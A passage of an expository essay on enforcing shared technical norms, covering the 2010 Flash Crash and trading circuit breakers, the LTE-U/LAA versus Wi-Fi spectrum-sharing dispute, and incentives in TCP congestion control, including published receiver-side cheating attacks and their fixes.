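| Participant | Rule | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Sell program | Sell 9 per cent of recent volume | Sold faster as trading became frantic |
| High-frequency traders | Never hold more than a few thousand contracts | Sold into a falling market |
| Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets | Buy the cheaper product and sell the dearer one | Carried the fall from futures to shares |
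| Market makers' safety systems | Stop after an extreme price move | Removed buyers when sellers most needed them |
| Market makers' nominal quotes | Always show a price to buy and a price to sell | Allowed trades at a penny or $100,000 |

Any one of these programs could have passed a test on its own. CME Group (2010) stated that the exchange's safeguards also "operated as designed", the words that solar plant owners later used about Odessa. By CME Group's figures, the selling company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was selling.

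The sell program and the market makers both responded to unreliable signals. The program treated high volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, but much of the volume came from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts. Market makers took the speed of the fall as a sign that their data might be wrong and withdrew, which made prices fall faster.

### How much the sell program mattered

The company sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, or 6,700 a minute. Prices rose throughout that second period, so heavy selling was not enough by itself to make the market fall. Some other factor must explain why buyers disappeared at 2:45 and came back seconds later.

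Berman answered that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues tested part of this with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of slower intermediaries did not exceed 1,500.

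So the fast traders had never been able to absorb an order of 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, though their usual trading volume made it look as if they could. The study supports the staffs' account but is not independent of it, because the staffs drew on an early version and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC. It also shows that holdings and prices moved together, but does not show which caused the other.

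Analysts disagree about whether the program pushed prices down directly. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, thinks the seller never sent orders that would trade at once against existing offers to buy. Such a seller would have been waiting for buyers to come to it. Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this with a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's own data and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

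Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. If traders stop buying in Chicago and selling elsewhere, a large seller in Chicago can sell only to buyers there and has to accept much lower prices. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that share prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices drifted apart first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and the order of events does not rule out a common cause for the price gaps and the crash.

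In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with no intention of trading. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-mini's order book at millisecond intervals. They found a large surplus of sell orders far from the current price, as the charge implied, but such surpluses had little or no effect on later prices on the days they sampled. They thought the large sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain the crash, and they built a simulation that could produce a crash in the same way.

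Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Public reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label showing that they were late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This was shortly after the pause, so timing alone cannot separate the two explanations. Berman's interviews found that most of the firms that provided liquidity in individual shares took prices directly from the exchanges, which is evidence against the explanation based on late reports. Aldrich and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and tenuous", and the pause remains the simpler explanation.

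### Price bands and trading pauses

CME could pause all trading in the E-mini on its own because the contract traded nowhere else, but American shares trade on many exchanges. Suppose exchange A has offers to buy 6,000 shares and exchange B has offers to buy 4,000. Together they could handle a sale of 8,000 shares. If A pauses alone, the sale will go to B, exhaust its offers and push the price down.

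Investigators at first suspected that the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) own pauses had made the 2010 crash worse in this way. The firms they interviewed said that the NYSE's pauses had not stopped them from trading. Berman instead blamed the firms' own uncoordinated pauses, comparing them to a stadium where half the spectators stand and the other half sit.

The first remedy was a circuit breaker that stopped trading in a share if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. It covered the companies in the S&P 500 at first, and about a dozen shares set it off in the first few months. A circuit breaker of this kind responds only after trades have taken place at the extreme price. Its successor, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents those trades:

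1. The reference price is the average over the previous five minutes. Suppose it is $40.
2. A band around it sets the permitted prices. With a band of 5 per cent, trades can take place only between $38 and $42.
3. If the most that buyers will pay is $37.90, no trade can take place. Buyers have 15 seconds to return.
4. If trading still cannot take place within the band, the share pauses for five minutes.

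The SEC's staff say the price bands are meant to reduce clearly mistaken trades and trading pauses. Exchanges introduced the bands in April 2013 for the most heavily traded shares, at first only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:30 p.m. That August, they began extending them to the whole trading day and to other shares.

The band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share falls but not how far. A share that falls steadily by 1.5 per cent a minute stays about 3.7 per cent below its five-minute average, so it would never leave a 5 per cent band, yet it would lose about a quarter of its value in 20 minutes. That seems a reasonable compromise, since an exchange cannot know whether a gradual fall is justified.

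A common objection is that a pause can cause the fall it is meant to prevent, which is known as the magnet effect. If the lower limit is $38 and the price is $38.30, an investor who must sell that day may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell for five minutes. If many investors do the same, they push the price to the limit. A five-second pause like the one in Chicago gives them much less reason to hurry. The effect is difficult to measure because shares near their limit are usually falling for other reasons. Researchers have to estimate how the shares would have moved without a limit.

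### 24 August 2015

The new rules required all exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time, but they did not coordinate pauses between securities whose prices depend on each other. This mattered for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund and selling the shares in the basket when the fund is too cheap, and doing the reverse when it is too expensive.

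On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. The NYSE opened many shares late and by hand. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that in the first 15 minutes more than 20 per cent of S&P 500 companies fell to daily lows at least 10 per cent below the previous close. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports SEC chair Mary Jo White's statement that Limit Up-Limit Down paused a number of securities, many of them funds and similar products, and that some appeared to trade far below the value of their holdings.

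An example shows why pauses can have this effect. A fund holds 100 shares of equal weight and was worth $100 at the previous close. Eighty of the shares are trading, all down 5 per cent, and are now worth $76. The other 20, previously worth $20, have not opened or are paused. They could reopen at a total value between $16 and $20, so the fund is worth between $92 and $96. An arbitrageur who cannot yet sell those 20 shares has good reason not to pay more than $92 for the fund. If the fund itself then pauses, the arbitrageur cannot trade it even at that price.

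In an analysis published by the SEC, its economists found that 302 of the 1,569 ETFs trading that morning, or 19.2 per cent, had price moves large enough to set off pauses. Among 20 very similar funds of American shares, four measures perfectly separated the funds that paused from those that did not: jumps in trading volume, drops in the number of available offers, correlation with the S&P 500, and turnover. A fund's size, usual trading volume, usual volatility and average liquidity did not predict pauses. The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists had at least eight measures to choose from and only 20 funds to classify.

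The SEC's staff also studied how the exchanges opened and reopened trading that morning and, according to the law firm Katten, found no uniform approach. A shared rule for stopping trading solves only part of the problem if each exchange restarts in its own way.

### Limits on messages

Exchanges also set message limits. A throttle caps the number of messages each connection can send per second, which protects the exchange's computers but can delay a cancellation when the trader most needs it. An order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages a trader sends divided by the number of trades it completes. If a firm sends 10,000 messages and makes 50 trades, its ratio is 200. If the limit is 100, the exchange might charge for the 5,000 excess messages.

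MiFID II requires European trading venues to be able to limit the ratio of orders to trades and to slow the flow of orders if their systems approach capacity. In 2012, Italy's stock exchange introduced an order-to-trade fee and Canada introduced a charge for messages.

These fees are aimed at traders who flood the market with orders they do not mean to complete, but market makers also send many messages for each trade. A firm that quotes prices on five exchanges for 100 funds following the same index has to send 500 messages when the index moves. Charging for them gives the firm a reason to quote on fewer exchanges, or to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices so it can change them less often. Investors would then pay part of the fee through worse prices. An exchange could exempt market makers, but it would then have to decide who qualifies and what they must do in return.

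The fees would probably not have prevented the 2010 crash. Waddell & Reed's program sent orders intended to be filled, and the rapid trading among high-frequency firms would have improved their ratios by adding trades. The number of messages was not a reliable warning either. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when CME handled a record number of messages. Apart from the crash, the E-mini's price followed a similar path on both afternoons, but the largest sustained burst of messages came on 9 August 2011.

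## LTE and Wi-Fi in the same radio band

Unlike a stock exchange or a power grid, an unlicensed radio band has no operator who can refuse access once a regulator has approved the equipment. Wi-Fi developed in such bands. In the mid-2010s, mobile operators wanted to use one of them, at 5 GHz, for LTE, the technology of 4G phones. Engineers on both sides accepted that the two systems should share the band fairly, but they disagreed about how quiet a channel must be before a device may transmit on it.

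### How Wi-Fi devices take turns

Two radios that transmit on one channel at the same time can garble each other's signals. Wi-Fi reduces the risk with listen-before-talk, the rule that a radio checks whether a channel is free before it transmits. Mehrnoush, Sathya and colleagues (2018), in *Analytical Modeling of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence*, describe the steps:

1. The device listens until the channel has been free for 34 microseconds.
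2. It draws a random number, typically from 0 to 15 at first, and counts down by one for every 9 microseconds that the channel stays free.
3. If another device starts transmitting, it pauses the count and resumes once the channel has again been free for 34 microseconds.
4. At zero it transmits, then waits for an acknowledgement.
5. If none arrives, it assumes a collision and doubles the range of numbers for its next draw, up to a limit.

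Suppose device A draws a random wait of 3 time slots and device B draws 7. A transmits first, and B pauses its countdown with 4 slots left. If A then draws 9 for its next packet, B transmits next.

The doubling adapts the rule to the number of competing devices. If 30 devices each draw one of 16 numbers, a given device has about a 15 per cent chance of drawing a number that no other device has. The chance rises to about 40 per cent with 32 numbers and 80 per cent with 128. Like a TCP sender that doubles its timer, a Wi-Fi device can adjust without information about how many others there are.

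### LTE-U and its timetable

LTE was not designed to share frequencies with other systems. A base station schedules every transmission on frequencies for which the operator holds an exclusive licence. Licensed frequencies are scarce, but nearly 600 MHz around 5 GHz was open to unlicensed equipment, according to *On the Fairness of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence* (Mehrnoush and Roy, 2018). Operators planned to keep a licensed channel for control signals and add unlicensed ones for faster downloads.

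LTE-U was the quicker of two designs. Its base station switches on and off on a schedule. *LtFi* (2017) describes cycles of 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds and says the chip maker Qualcomm recommended that the base station transmit for at most half of each. Wi-Fi devices find the channel busy while the base station transmits and use the rest of the cycle.

The LTE-U base station adjusts its share of airtime to the Wi-Fi it detects. *Machine Learning enabled Spectrum Sharing in Dense LTE-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence Scenarios* (2020) gives the limits as 95 per cent when the base station detects no Wi-Fi access point and 33 per cent when it detects more than one. With two access points, the 33 per cent limit gives LTE-U and both access points equal shares, whereas a 50 per cent share for LTE-U would leave each access point 25 per cent. A third access point would cut the Wi-Fi networks to about 22 per cent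 each, while LTE-U kept its 33. The specification gave no method for counting access points. An access point that the base station could not detect was worst off, because the base station would then transmit for longer.

Early studies reached opposite conclusions. *Wi-Fi Coexistence with Duty Cycled LTE-U* (2016) contrasts simulations in which LTE-U badly degraded Wi-Fi with a study that called LTE-U a better neighbour to Wi-Fi than Wi-Fi itself. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the simulations had no scheme for sharing the channel, while the favourable result depended on a proper timetable. The model in *Modeling, Simulation and Fairness Analysis of Wi-Fi and Unlicensed LTE Coexistence* (Mehrnoush, Patidar and colleagues, 2018) supports the favourable result for crowded channels. As the number of Wi-Fi devices grew, a Wi-Fi network got more throughput beside LTE scheduled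 to transmit 50 per cent of the time than beside an identical Wi-Fi network, probably because the LTE base station did not join the Wi-Fi devices' random draw for turns to transmit.

LTE-U was usable in the United States, China and India, where the rules did not require devices to listen for other users before transmitting. An industry group, the LTE-U Forum, wrote the specification outside the usual standards bodies. The trade publication FierceWirelessTech gave this as one reason the Wi-Fi and cable industries were hostile to LTE-U. Analysts it consulted expected that using LTE-U rather than waiting for the standardised design would give Verizon and T-Mobile a head start of six months or more.

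The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, invited comments on LTE in unlicensed bands in 2015. It then let Qualcomm and Verizon run small trials at two sites, according to *Extending LTE into the Unlicensed Spectrum* (2017). Meanwhile, the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, drew up a coexistence test plan for LTE-U. The LTE-U and Wi-Fi sides argued over the plan's timing because it was delaying commercial deployment. The FCC approved the first LTE-U base stations in February 2017.

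### LAA and listen-before-talk

3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, specified the slower design, Licensed Assisted Access (LAA), in 2016. An LAA base station listens for other transmissions before sending its own, so operators could also use it in Europe and Japan, where the rules require this.

Two networks that both listen before transmitting can still share a band unequally. The European standard for 5 GHz equipment, EN 301 893, used to let makers choose between Wi-Fi's procedure and a simpler one in which the range of random waiting times did not grow after a collision. CableLabs' *Wi-Fi vs EU LBT* (2014), from the cable industry's research laboratory, simulated a Wi-Fi network beside an LTE network that followed the simpler rule. With 15 devices on each network, the Wi-Fi devices' rate of successful transmissions was 77 per cent lower than beside another Wi-Fi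 network, and with 20 devices it was 88 per cent lower. With four or fewer on each, both networks did well. The Wi-Fi devices lost out because they waited longer after every collision and the LTE devices did not, much as TCP senders give way to a program that ignores packet loss.

3GPP chose the version with doubling, though important differences from Wi-Fi remained.

| | Wi-Fi (802.11ac) | LAA |
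|---|---|---|
| Defers to a Wi-Fi signal above | −82 dBm | −72 dBm |
| Defers to any other signal above | −62 dBm | −72 dBm |
| Doubles its range after | one missing acknowledgement | 80 per cent negative acknowledgements |
| Longest turn for ordinary data | about 2.5 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds, or 10 if no Wi-Fi is present |
| Starts sending data | at once | at the next half-millisecond boundary |

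An LTE base station that wins the channel may have to wait up to half a millisecond for the next timing boundary before it can send data, and a Wi-Fi device could start transmitting in that time. The base station can prevent this by sending a reservation signal, which carries no data but keeps the channel busy.

### What counts as fair

3GPP's goal was that an LAA network should reduce a neighbouring Wi-Fi network's throughput, or add to its delay, no more than a second Wi-Fi network would in its place. The harm test later proposed for congestion control uses the same idea. The goal protects existing users and gives testers something to measure, but Mehrnoush and Roy call it one-sided because it ignores LAA's own performance.

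Suppose two Wi-Fi networks on one channel get 15 Mbps each, and an LAA network then replaces the second. If the first still gets 15 Mbps, the goal is met whether LAA gets 2 Mbps or 40. If the first falls to 14 Mbps while LAA gets 60, the goal is not met, even though the channel's total throughput has more than doubled. Mehrnoush and Roy also examine proportional fairness, which in a Wi-Fi network amounts to giving each station equal airtime. They note that industry studies tended to use hand-picked examples that favoured their sponsors' side.

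### What −62, −72 and −82 dBm mean

A radio treats a channel as busy when the power it receives exceeds a threshold, given in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so −72 dBm is a tenth of the power of −62 dBm, and −82 dBm is a hundredth. A radio with a lower threshold is more sensitive, so it holds off transmitting for weaker signals.

Wi-Fi uses two thresholds because every Wi-Fi transmission opens with a known pattern, the preamble, which other Wi-Fi devices can recognise at −82 dBm (preamble detection). For signals they cannot decode, such as LTE, Wi-Fi devices measure only the energy and defer above −62 dBm. LAA uses energy detection for all signals, normally at −72 dBm.

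Each threshold corresponds to a distance. Indoors, received power often falls roughly with the cube of the distance (a path-loss exponent of 3). If all the radios transmit with equal power, a signal ten times weaker therefore comes from a transmitter about 2.2 (∛10) times as far away. Suppose a signal drops to −62 dBm after 20 metres.

| Threshold | Who uses it | Received power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
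| −62 dBm | Wi-Fi, for signals other than Wi-Fi | 631 picowatts | 20 m |
| −72 dBm | LAA, for all signals | 63 picowatts | 43 m |
| −77 dBm | Proposed for LAA by the Wi-Fi side | 20 picowatts | 63 m |
| −82 dBm | Wi-Fi, for other Wi-Fi | 6.3 picowatts | 93 m |

An LAA base station 60 metres from a Wi-Fi access point would therefore transmit over the access point's signal, whereas a second Wi-Fi access point at that distance would wait. At 30 metres, the LAA base station would wait for the access point, but the access point would not wait for the base station. Each side could cite a distance at which the other failed to give way.

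### Letters between the two standards bodies

IEEE 802, the committee responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, tried to influence LAA before 3GPP finished it. Its chairman told the FCC that he wanted continued collaboration (Nikolich, 2015, *In response to FCC Public Notice DA 15-516*), and attached slides that IEEE 802 had presented to 3GPP in Beijing in August 2015. In the slides, IEEE 802 called a decision by regulators "not ideal" and industry consensus the best option, partly because detailed regulations are hard to enforce.

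IEEE 802 followed in March 2016 with twelve comments on the LAA specification (Nikolich, 2016, *Liaison Statement to 3GPP from IEEE 802 LMSC*). It objected that LAA could be 20 dB less sensitive to Wi-Fi than Wi-Fi devices were to each other, because the LAA threshold could rise to −62 dBm for low-powered base stations. It asked 3GPP either to make LAA recognise Wi-Fi preambles or to lower its energy threshold to −77 dBm or less. *Review of 3GPP LAA Specification Rel. 13* (Nikolich, 2016) had listed the status of all twelve comments by August.

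| State in August 2016 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Settled | Define how the range of random numbers changes; define the steps of listening |
| Largely or partly agreed | Define when a device must draw a number; cap the length of a turn; keep low-priority data out of high-priority turns; limit periodic signals that skip the normal wait |
| Agreement possible | Send no energy just to block others; stop when the data ends |
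| Not agreed | Detect neighbours with enough sensitivity; align time slots; align groups of channels; respond to comparable signs of congestion |

Most of the agreement concerned ambiguities in the text, which could be fixed without either side giving anything up. 3GPP also capped the periodic signals at 5 per cent of airtime, though IEEE 802 noted that Wi-Fi's equivalent normally took less than 1 per cent. On reservation signals, 3GPP answered that its standard did not require them and that LAA worked well without them. IEEE 802 then asked for a note telling makers not to use them. A proposal to ban them in Europe divided the committee that maintains EN 301 893 at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

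The dispute about sensitivity rested on an assumption about the strength of Wi-Fi links. 3GPP defended the −72 dBm threshold with simulations of an indoor layout in which half of the Wi-Fi links had a signal stronger than −48 dBm. IEEE 802 cited measurements of real networks, where typical links were much weaker. If LAA interference reaches a phone at −72 dBm, the phone can probably decode a Wi-Fi signal of −48 dBm, which is 250 times as strong, but probably not one of −70 dBm, which is only 1.6 times as strong. A simulation with few weak links will therefore make almost any threshold look fair. IEEE 802 had the stronger argument, although its own preferred figure also came from simulations.

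3GPP in turn asked IEEE 802 to adopt an energy-detection threshold of −72 dBm in its next Wi-Fi standard, 802.11ax. IEEE 802 refused because the new devices would have been at a disadvantage against billions of older ones that deferred only above −62 dBm. Floyd had a similar worry about a "faster TCP".

The last exchange appears in Stephens (2017), *Liaison statement from 3GPP TSG RAN WG1 & WG4 to IEEE 802*. 3GPP conceded that a single threshold might be "sub-optimal" in some situations. It stressed that −72 dBm was an upper bound for a base station at normal power, and that makers could program base stations to lower the threshold where necessary. It also noted that ETSI had settled on −72 dBm for all new 5 GHz systems in its standard EN 301 893. 3GPP expected Wi-Fi makers to use that figure only in regions that follow the European standard, and had heard that some IEEE 802 members would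 seek an exemption even there.

3GPP and IEEE 802 also failed to agree on testing. 3GPP had promised tests with several LAA and Wi-Fi devices together, including some with Wi-Fi signals too weak for LAA to detect. IEEE 802 complained that these tests were only about 30 per cent complete and asked for a commitment to run them before anyone deployed LAA. The 3GPP working groups answered that the timing of tests and the certification of devices were outside their remit. When IEEE 802 suggested extending the Wi-Fi Alliance's LTE-U tests to LAA, the working groups replied that their own framework was sufficient.

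The single-device tests that existed included the detection threshold, the maximum length of a turn and the minimum idle time. IEEE 802 noted that the threshold test allowed an error of 4 dB, so a base station that reacted only above −68 dBm would presumably pass. In the example above, it would detect an access point up to 32 metres away instead of 43.

### Laboratory tests and a pole in Chicago

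Mehrnoush, Sathya and colleagues used programmable radios to test sharing on a single 20 MHz channel. They first ran two Wi-Fi access points together, then replaced one with an LAA base station. The results below, in Mbps, are for the fastest settings and assume that the two Wi-Fi access points split their total equally.

| Arrangement | Wi-Fi access point | Its neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
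| Two Wi-Fi access points | 17.7 | 17.7 | 35.4 |
| Wi-Fi and LAA with 2-millisecond turns | 5.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Wi-Fi and LAA with 8-millisecond turns | 1.4 | 57.8 | 59.2 |

By 3GPP's own definition, LAA failed badly, because the Wi-Fi access point lost 71 per cent of its throughput in one case and 92 per cent in the other. The difference in turn length explains most of the gap. The access point sent one packet of 2,048 bytes per turn, which takes 0.3 milliseconds at 54 Mbps, while LAA held the channel for up to 8 milliseconds. At the slowest settings, where a packet takes 1.8 milliseconds, the losses were 15 and 55 per cent. A Wi-Fi device that bundled packets into longer turns would have done better. The researchers also changed Wi-Fi's waiting rules between the tests, so the comparison is not exact.

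Some settings of their mathematical model also favour 3GPP. If Wi-Fi devices double their range only once, LAA base stations double theirs up to six times, and LAA's turns last 3 milliseconds, then with eight or more transmitters each Wi-Fi device does better than it would in an all-Wi-Fi network. Both camps could therefore get honest but contradictory results by choosing different settings.

In the model, the threshold determines the probability that a radio detects the other system. When the signal is −72 dBm, a radio with a threshold of −62 dBm never detects it, one set at −72 dBm detects it 55 per cent of the time, and one set at −82 dBm always does. Wi-Fi's throughput rises as LAA detects more Wi-Fi transmissions, and falls as Wi-Fi detects more LAA transmissions and waits for them.

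Deferring to other transmissions can also waste capacity. *Enhancing LAA/Wi-Fi Coexistence via Concurrent Transmissions and Interference Cancellation*, by Guo, Li and Xiao, raises the detection thresholds to around −40 dBm so that both systems transmit at once. In one simulated layout, channel use rose from 0.92 to 1.6, where 1 would mean a single transmitter sending all the time. The method requires receivers that can subtract an unwanted signal, and it suits phones close to their own transmitter, whereas IEEE 802 was worried about weak links.

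Field evidence came after LAA was deployed. For *Hidden-nodes in coexisting LAA & Wi-Fi*, Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh (2021) put three Wi-Fi access points behind the windows of the University of Chicago bookstore, near an AT&T base station on a pole outside. They compared five phones downloading over Wi-Fi with four on Wi-Fi and one on LAA. Average Wi-Fi throughput per phone fell by up to 97 per cent near the access points and by up to 82 per cent near the base station. LAA throughput fell by about 35 per cent, from 175 to 114 Mbps.

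The strongest Wi-Fi signal at the LAA base station was −77 dBm, and the strongest LAA signal at a Wi-Fi access point was −84 dBm. Both were below the thresholds for waiting, so neither system waited for the other, even though the phones in between received both signals. Engineers call this the hidden-node problem. Wi-Fi networks deal with it by exchanging short messages that reserve the channel, but LAA equipment cannot decode those messages.

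In the same readings, the base station received the three access points' signals at −77, −80 and −81 dBm. IEEE 802's proposed energy threshold of −77 dBm would have detected at most one of them, whereas its proposed preamble detection at −82 dBm would have detected all three. Neither proposal would have made the access points detect the base station.

Sathya and colleagues disproved the common assumption that outdoor LAA and indoor Wi-Fi hardly affect each other. They could not change AT&T's settings, so they could not show how much of the loss the threshold caused. They also did not test 3GPP's definition, which would require replacing the base station with a Wi-Fi network in the same place.

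By then LAA was spreading through major American cities. The same base station delivered over 150 Mbps through its unlicensed channels and about 25 Mbps through its licensed one, which shows why LAA appealed to operators.

### The question returns at 6 GHz

5G has its own version of LAA, called NR-U (New Radio Unlicensed). The FCC opened the 6 GHz band to unlicensed devices in April 2020, and the band adds up to 1.2 GHz of spectrum in some countries, according to *Wi-Fi* (2025). *Next Generation Wi-Fi and 5G NR-U in the 6 GHz Bands* (2020) reports that no unlicensed devices were operating there yet. IEEE 802's best argument against a common threshold, the billions of older devices, therefore did not apply. 3GPP and IEEE held a joint workshop on coexistence in July 2019, before they completed the new standards, according to *Evolution of Small Cell from 4G to 6G* (2021).

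Researchers still disagree about how Wi-Fi and 5G should share the 6 GHz band. *Coexistence analysis of Wi-Fi 6E and 5G NR-U* (2025) simulated dense deployments and found that the energy threshold affected fairness more than the maximum length of a turn. Cutting NR-U's turns from 8 to 5 milliseconds made sharing fairer but raised Wi-Fi's throughput only slightly. The best results came from a common threshold of −62 or −72 dBm, or from −62 for Wi-Fi and −72 for 5G. IEEE 802 had opposed that last arrangement at 5 GHz, and its good results here suggest that the threshold matters less where most devices are close together.

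*Coexistence of 5G NR and Wi-Fi 6E/7 at 6 GHz* (2026) cites earlier work that found no consensus on whether energy detection, preamble detection or a mixture is fairest. The paper also measures interference by feeding a commercial Wi-Fi device's signal into a complete 5G system. According to the paper, no earlier hardware test had measured such interference at both the base station and the phone.

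Regulators are also considering a different kind of sharing. *Wi-Fi Self-Coexistence in the 6 GHz Band* (2026) cites an FCC announcement on expanding unlicensed use of the band and an announcement by Ofcom, the British regulator, on letting mobile networks and Wi-Fi share frequencies.

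## How the norms are enforced without a central owner

Radio equipment needs approval before its maker can sell it, so radio norms have a checkpoint even though nobody manages the band. Grid operators and exchanges have checkpoints too. The table compares these checkpoints with four other ways of getting independent parties to follow a norm.

| Means | Internet | Power grids | Trading | Unlicensed radio |
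|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at connection | None for most traffic | Connection agreement, backed by computer models and type tests | Exchange membership and conformance tests | Approval of the equipment |
| Default settings | Operating systems and router software | Factory settings of inverters | Each firm's own order limits | Makers' thresholds, up to the permitted maximum |
| Measurement and publicity | Researchers' tests | Published investigations of disturbances | Regulators' published findings | Researchers' field tests |
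| Restraint by the medium | Separate queues, where operators use them | Load shedding | Message throttles, price bands and pauses | Collisions, which cost both sides |
| Legal penalties | None specific to congestion | Fines, or loss of a guaranteed price | Fines, such as Knight's $12 million | Penalties for selling unapproved equipment |

An approval gate works because the applicant wants something from the body that controls it. The owner of a solar farm, for example, earns nothing until the grid operator connects it. But the gate usually checks one product at a single point in time. The plants that tripped near Odessa had all connected legally, and approval tests for LAA equipment could not settle whether its detection threshold was fair to Wi-Fi.

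The shared medium restrains its users continuously, but not always the party at fault. Load shedding cuts power to whole districts that did not cause the problem, whereas a router that gives each flow its own queue directly limits a flow that sends too much.

### What the internet has instead of a gate

Internet providers can disconnect customers, but they don't test customers' TCP software before connecting them. CUBIC and BBR were both in wide use before the IETF had approved either. Duke and Fairhurst therefore concentrate on what happens after release. They say experimental algorithms should run only where somebody is actively measuring them and can switch them off if they cause problems. If a company has already deployed an algorithm that IETF review can't change, Duke and Fairhurst still invite its developers to publish a description. Private networks such as data centres are an exception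 because one operator controls them.

Most compliance comes from default settings. Hardly anyone chooses a congestion control algorithm, since it comes with the operating system or the service. The norm therefore depends much more on the people who maintain a few operating systems and run the largest services than on billions of users. This makes compliance easy, but a poor default spreads as easily as a good one.

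Floyd and Fall, who wanted routers to penalise flows that do not respond to congestion, also considered relying on prices. They thought relying on prices alone was a gamble, because providers would have to add capacity and introduce workable charges faster than unresponsive traffic grew. Giving each flow its own queue limits how much it can take but gives its sender no incentive to slow down. Floyd and Fall saw no need for every provider to choose the same approach.

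### Does it pay to comply?

Suppose ten senders share a link that carries 20 packets a round, and the router drops the same proportion of each sender's packets when too many arrive. If each sends 2 packets, they all get through. If one sender doubles its rate, it gets about 3.6 packets through and the others get about 1.8 each, so they have a reason to double too. Once all ten have doubled, each sender again gets 2 through, but the router drops half of the 40 packets it receives.

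In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues examined whether this would happen with TCP. In their game, each player controls one connection and chooses how quickly to increase its window and how sharply to cut it, only to maximise its throughput. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, and asked how efficiently the network would run there.

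The answer depended on how the senders recovered from losses. With Reno's recovery method and routers that drop packets only when their queues are full, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient. With SACK, a newer method in which the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, the equilibrium was very inefficient, both with those routers and with routers using RED (random early detection), which start dropping packets before their queues are full.

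*Exploring Congestion Control*, a companion report by Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), suggests why greed is riskier for a sender using TCP Reno than for one using SACK. A Reno sender that loses more than a few packets from one window times out and starts again, so a greedy sender often hurts itself. A SACK sender can lose many packets from a window and carry on. Reno's crude recovery probably deterred greed by accident, and SACK removed that deterrent by improving TCP.

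Akella and colleagues' remedy needs no separate queue for each flow. It builds on CHOKe, in which a congested router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. The router does this without keeping records of individual flows. An arriving packet has a 40 per cent chance of a match if its flow fills 40 per cent of the queue, compared with 1 per cent if its flow fills 1 per cent. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* reached a related conclusion using a simpler model of selfish users sharing one switch. It found that the outcome depends crucially on the order in which the switch serves them.

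The game shows that the internet of 2002 was vulnerable to selfish senders, but not that users would become selfish. Players retune their software to gain an advantage, whereas most people never change theirs. The game also gives each player only one connection, so it leaves out the easiest way to take more bandwidth, which is to open several.

Not every departure from the norm is selfish. In one simulation in *Exploring Congestion Control*, the available capacity kept jumping up and down. The standard rule of additive increase and multiplicative decrease used 52 per cent of it, while a rule that both increased and decreased additively used 96 per cent. Under a different pattern of changes, the standard rule did better, using 97 per cent against 93. Allowing only the standard rule would have kept out useful improvements as well as greedy senders.

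### Cheating from the receiving end

The TCP norm mainly constrains the sender, but the sender learns about the network from the receiver's acknowledgements. The receiver is often the one who wants the file, so it may have a reason to cheat. In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) showed that a dishonest receiver can make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast and still receive the data reliably. They traced the problem to the standard itself, so a sender that implemented it correctly was just as exposed.

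A receiver can make a server send too fast even while the server's software obeys the norm. One method is to split acknowledgements, since slow start enlarges the window by one packet for each acknowledgement. If the receiver acknowledges each packet in three pieces, the window grows from 1 to 4, 16 and 64 packets in three round trips, when it should have reached 8. Another method is to acknowledge data before it arrives, which makes the path look faster than it is. In a test over a real network, this halved the time to download a file from the web.

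Savage and colleagues also showed how to change TCP to prevent this. Savage (2003) pointed out in a mailing-list message, *Is a non-TCP solution dead?*, that Linux already handled split acknowledgements well because its senders enlarged the window only when the receiver had acknowledged a whole packet.

A receiver that hides signs of congestion is harder to catch. Some routers can mark a packet instead of dropping it, which is called explicit congestion notification (ECN), and the receiver is supposed to report the mark. The ECN nonce is a random bit that the sender puts in each packet and that a mark erases. A receiver that conceals a mark has to guess the bit, so it has about one chance in a thousand of concealing ten marks without a mistake. According to *Re-ECN and the ECN Nonce*, from the Berkeley research centre ICIR, the weakness of this method with TCP is that the sender cannot distinguish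 a receiver that refuses to cooperate from one that does not support ECN. The sender could give better service to receivers that do cooperate, which would give receivers a reason to be honest.

Years after Savage's paper, engineers had no evidence that any TCP software used these attacks. The receiver's software comes with the operating system, so a company that shipped a cheating version would be easy to identify.

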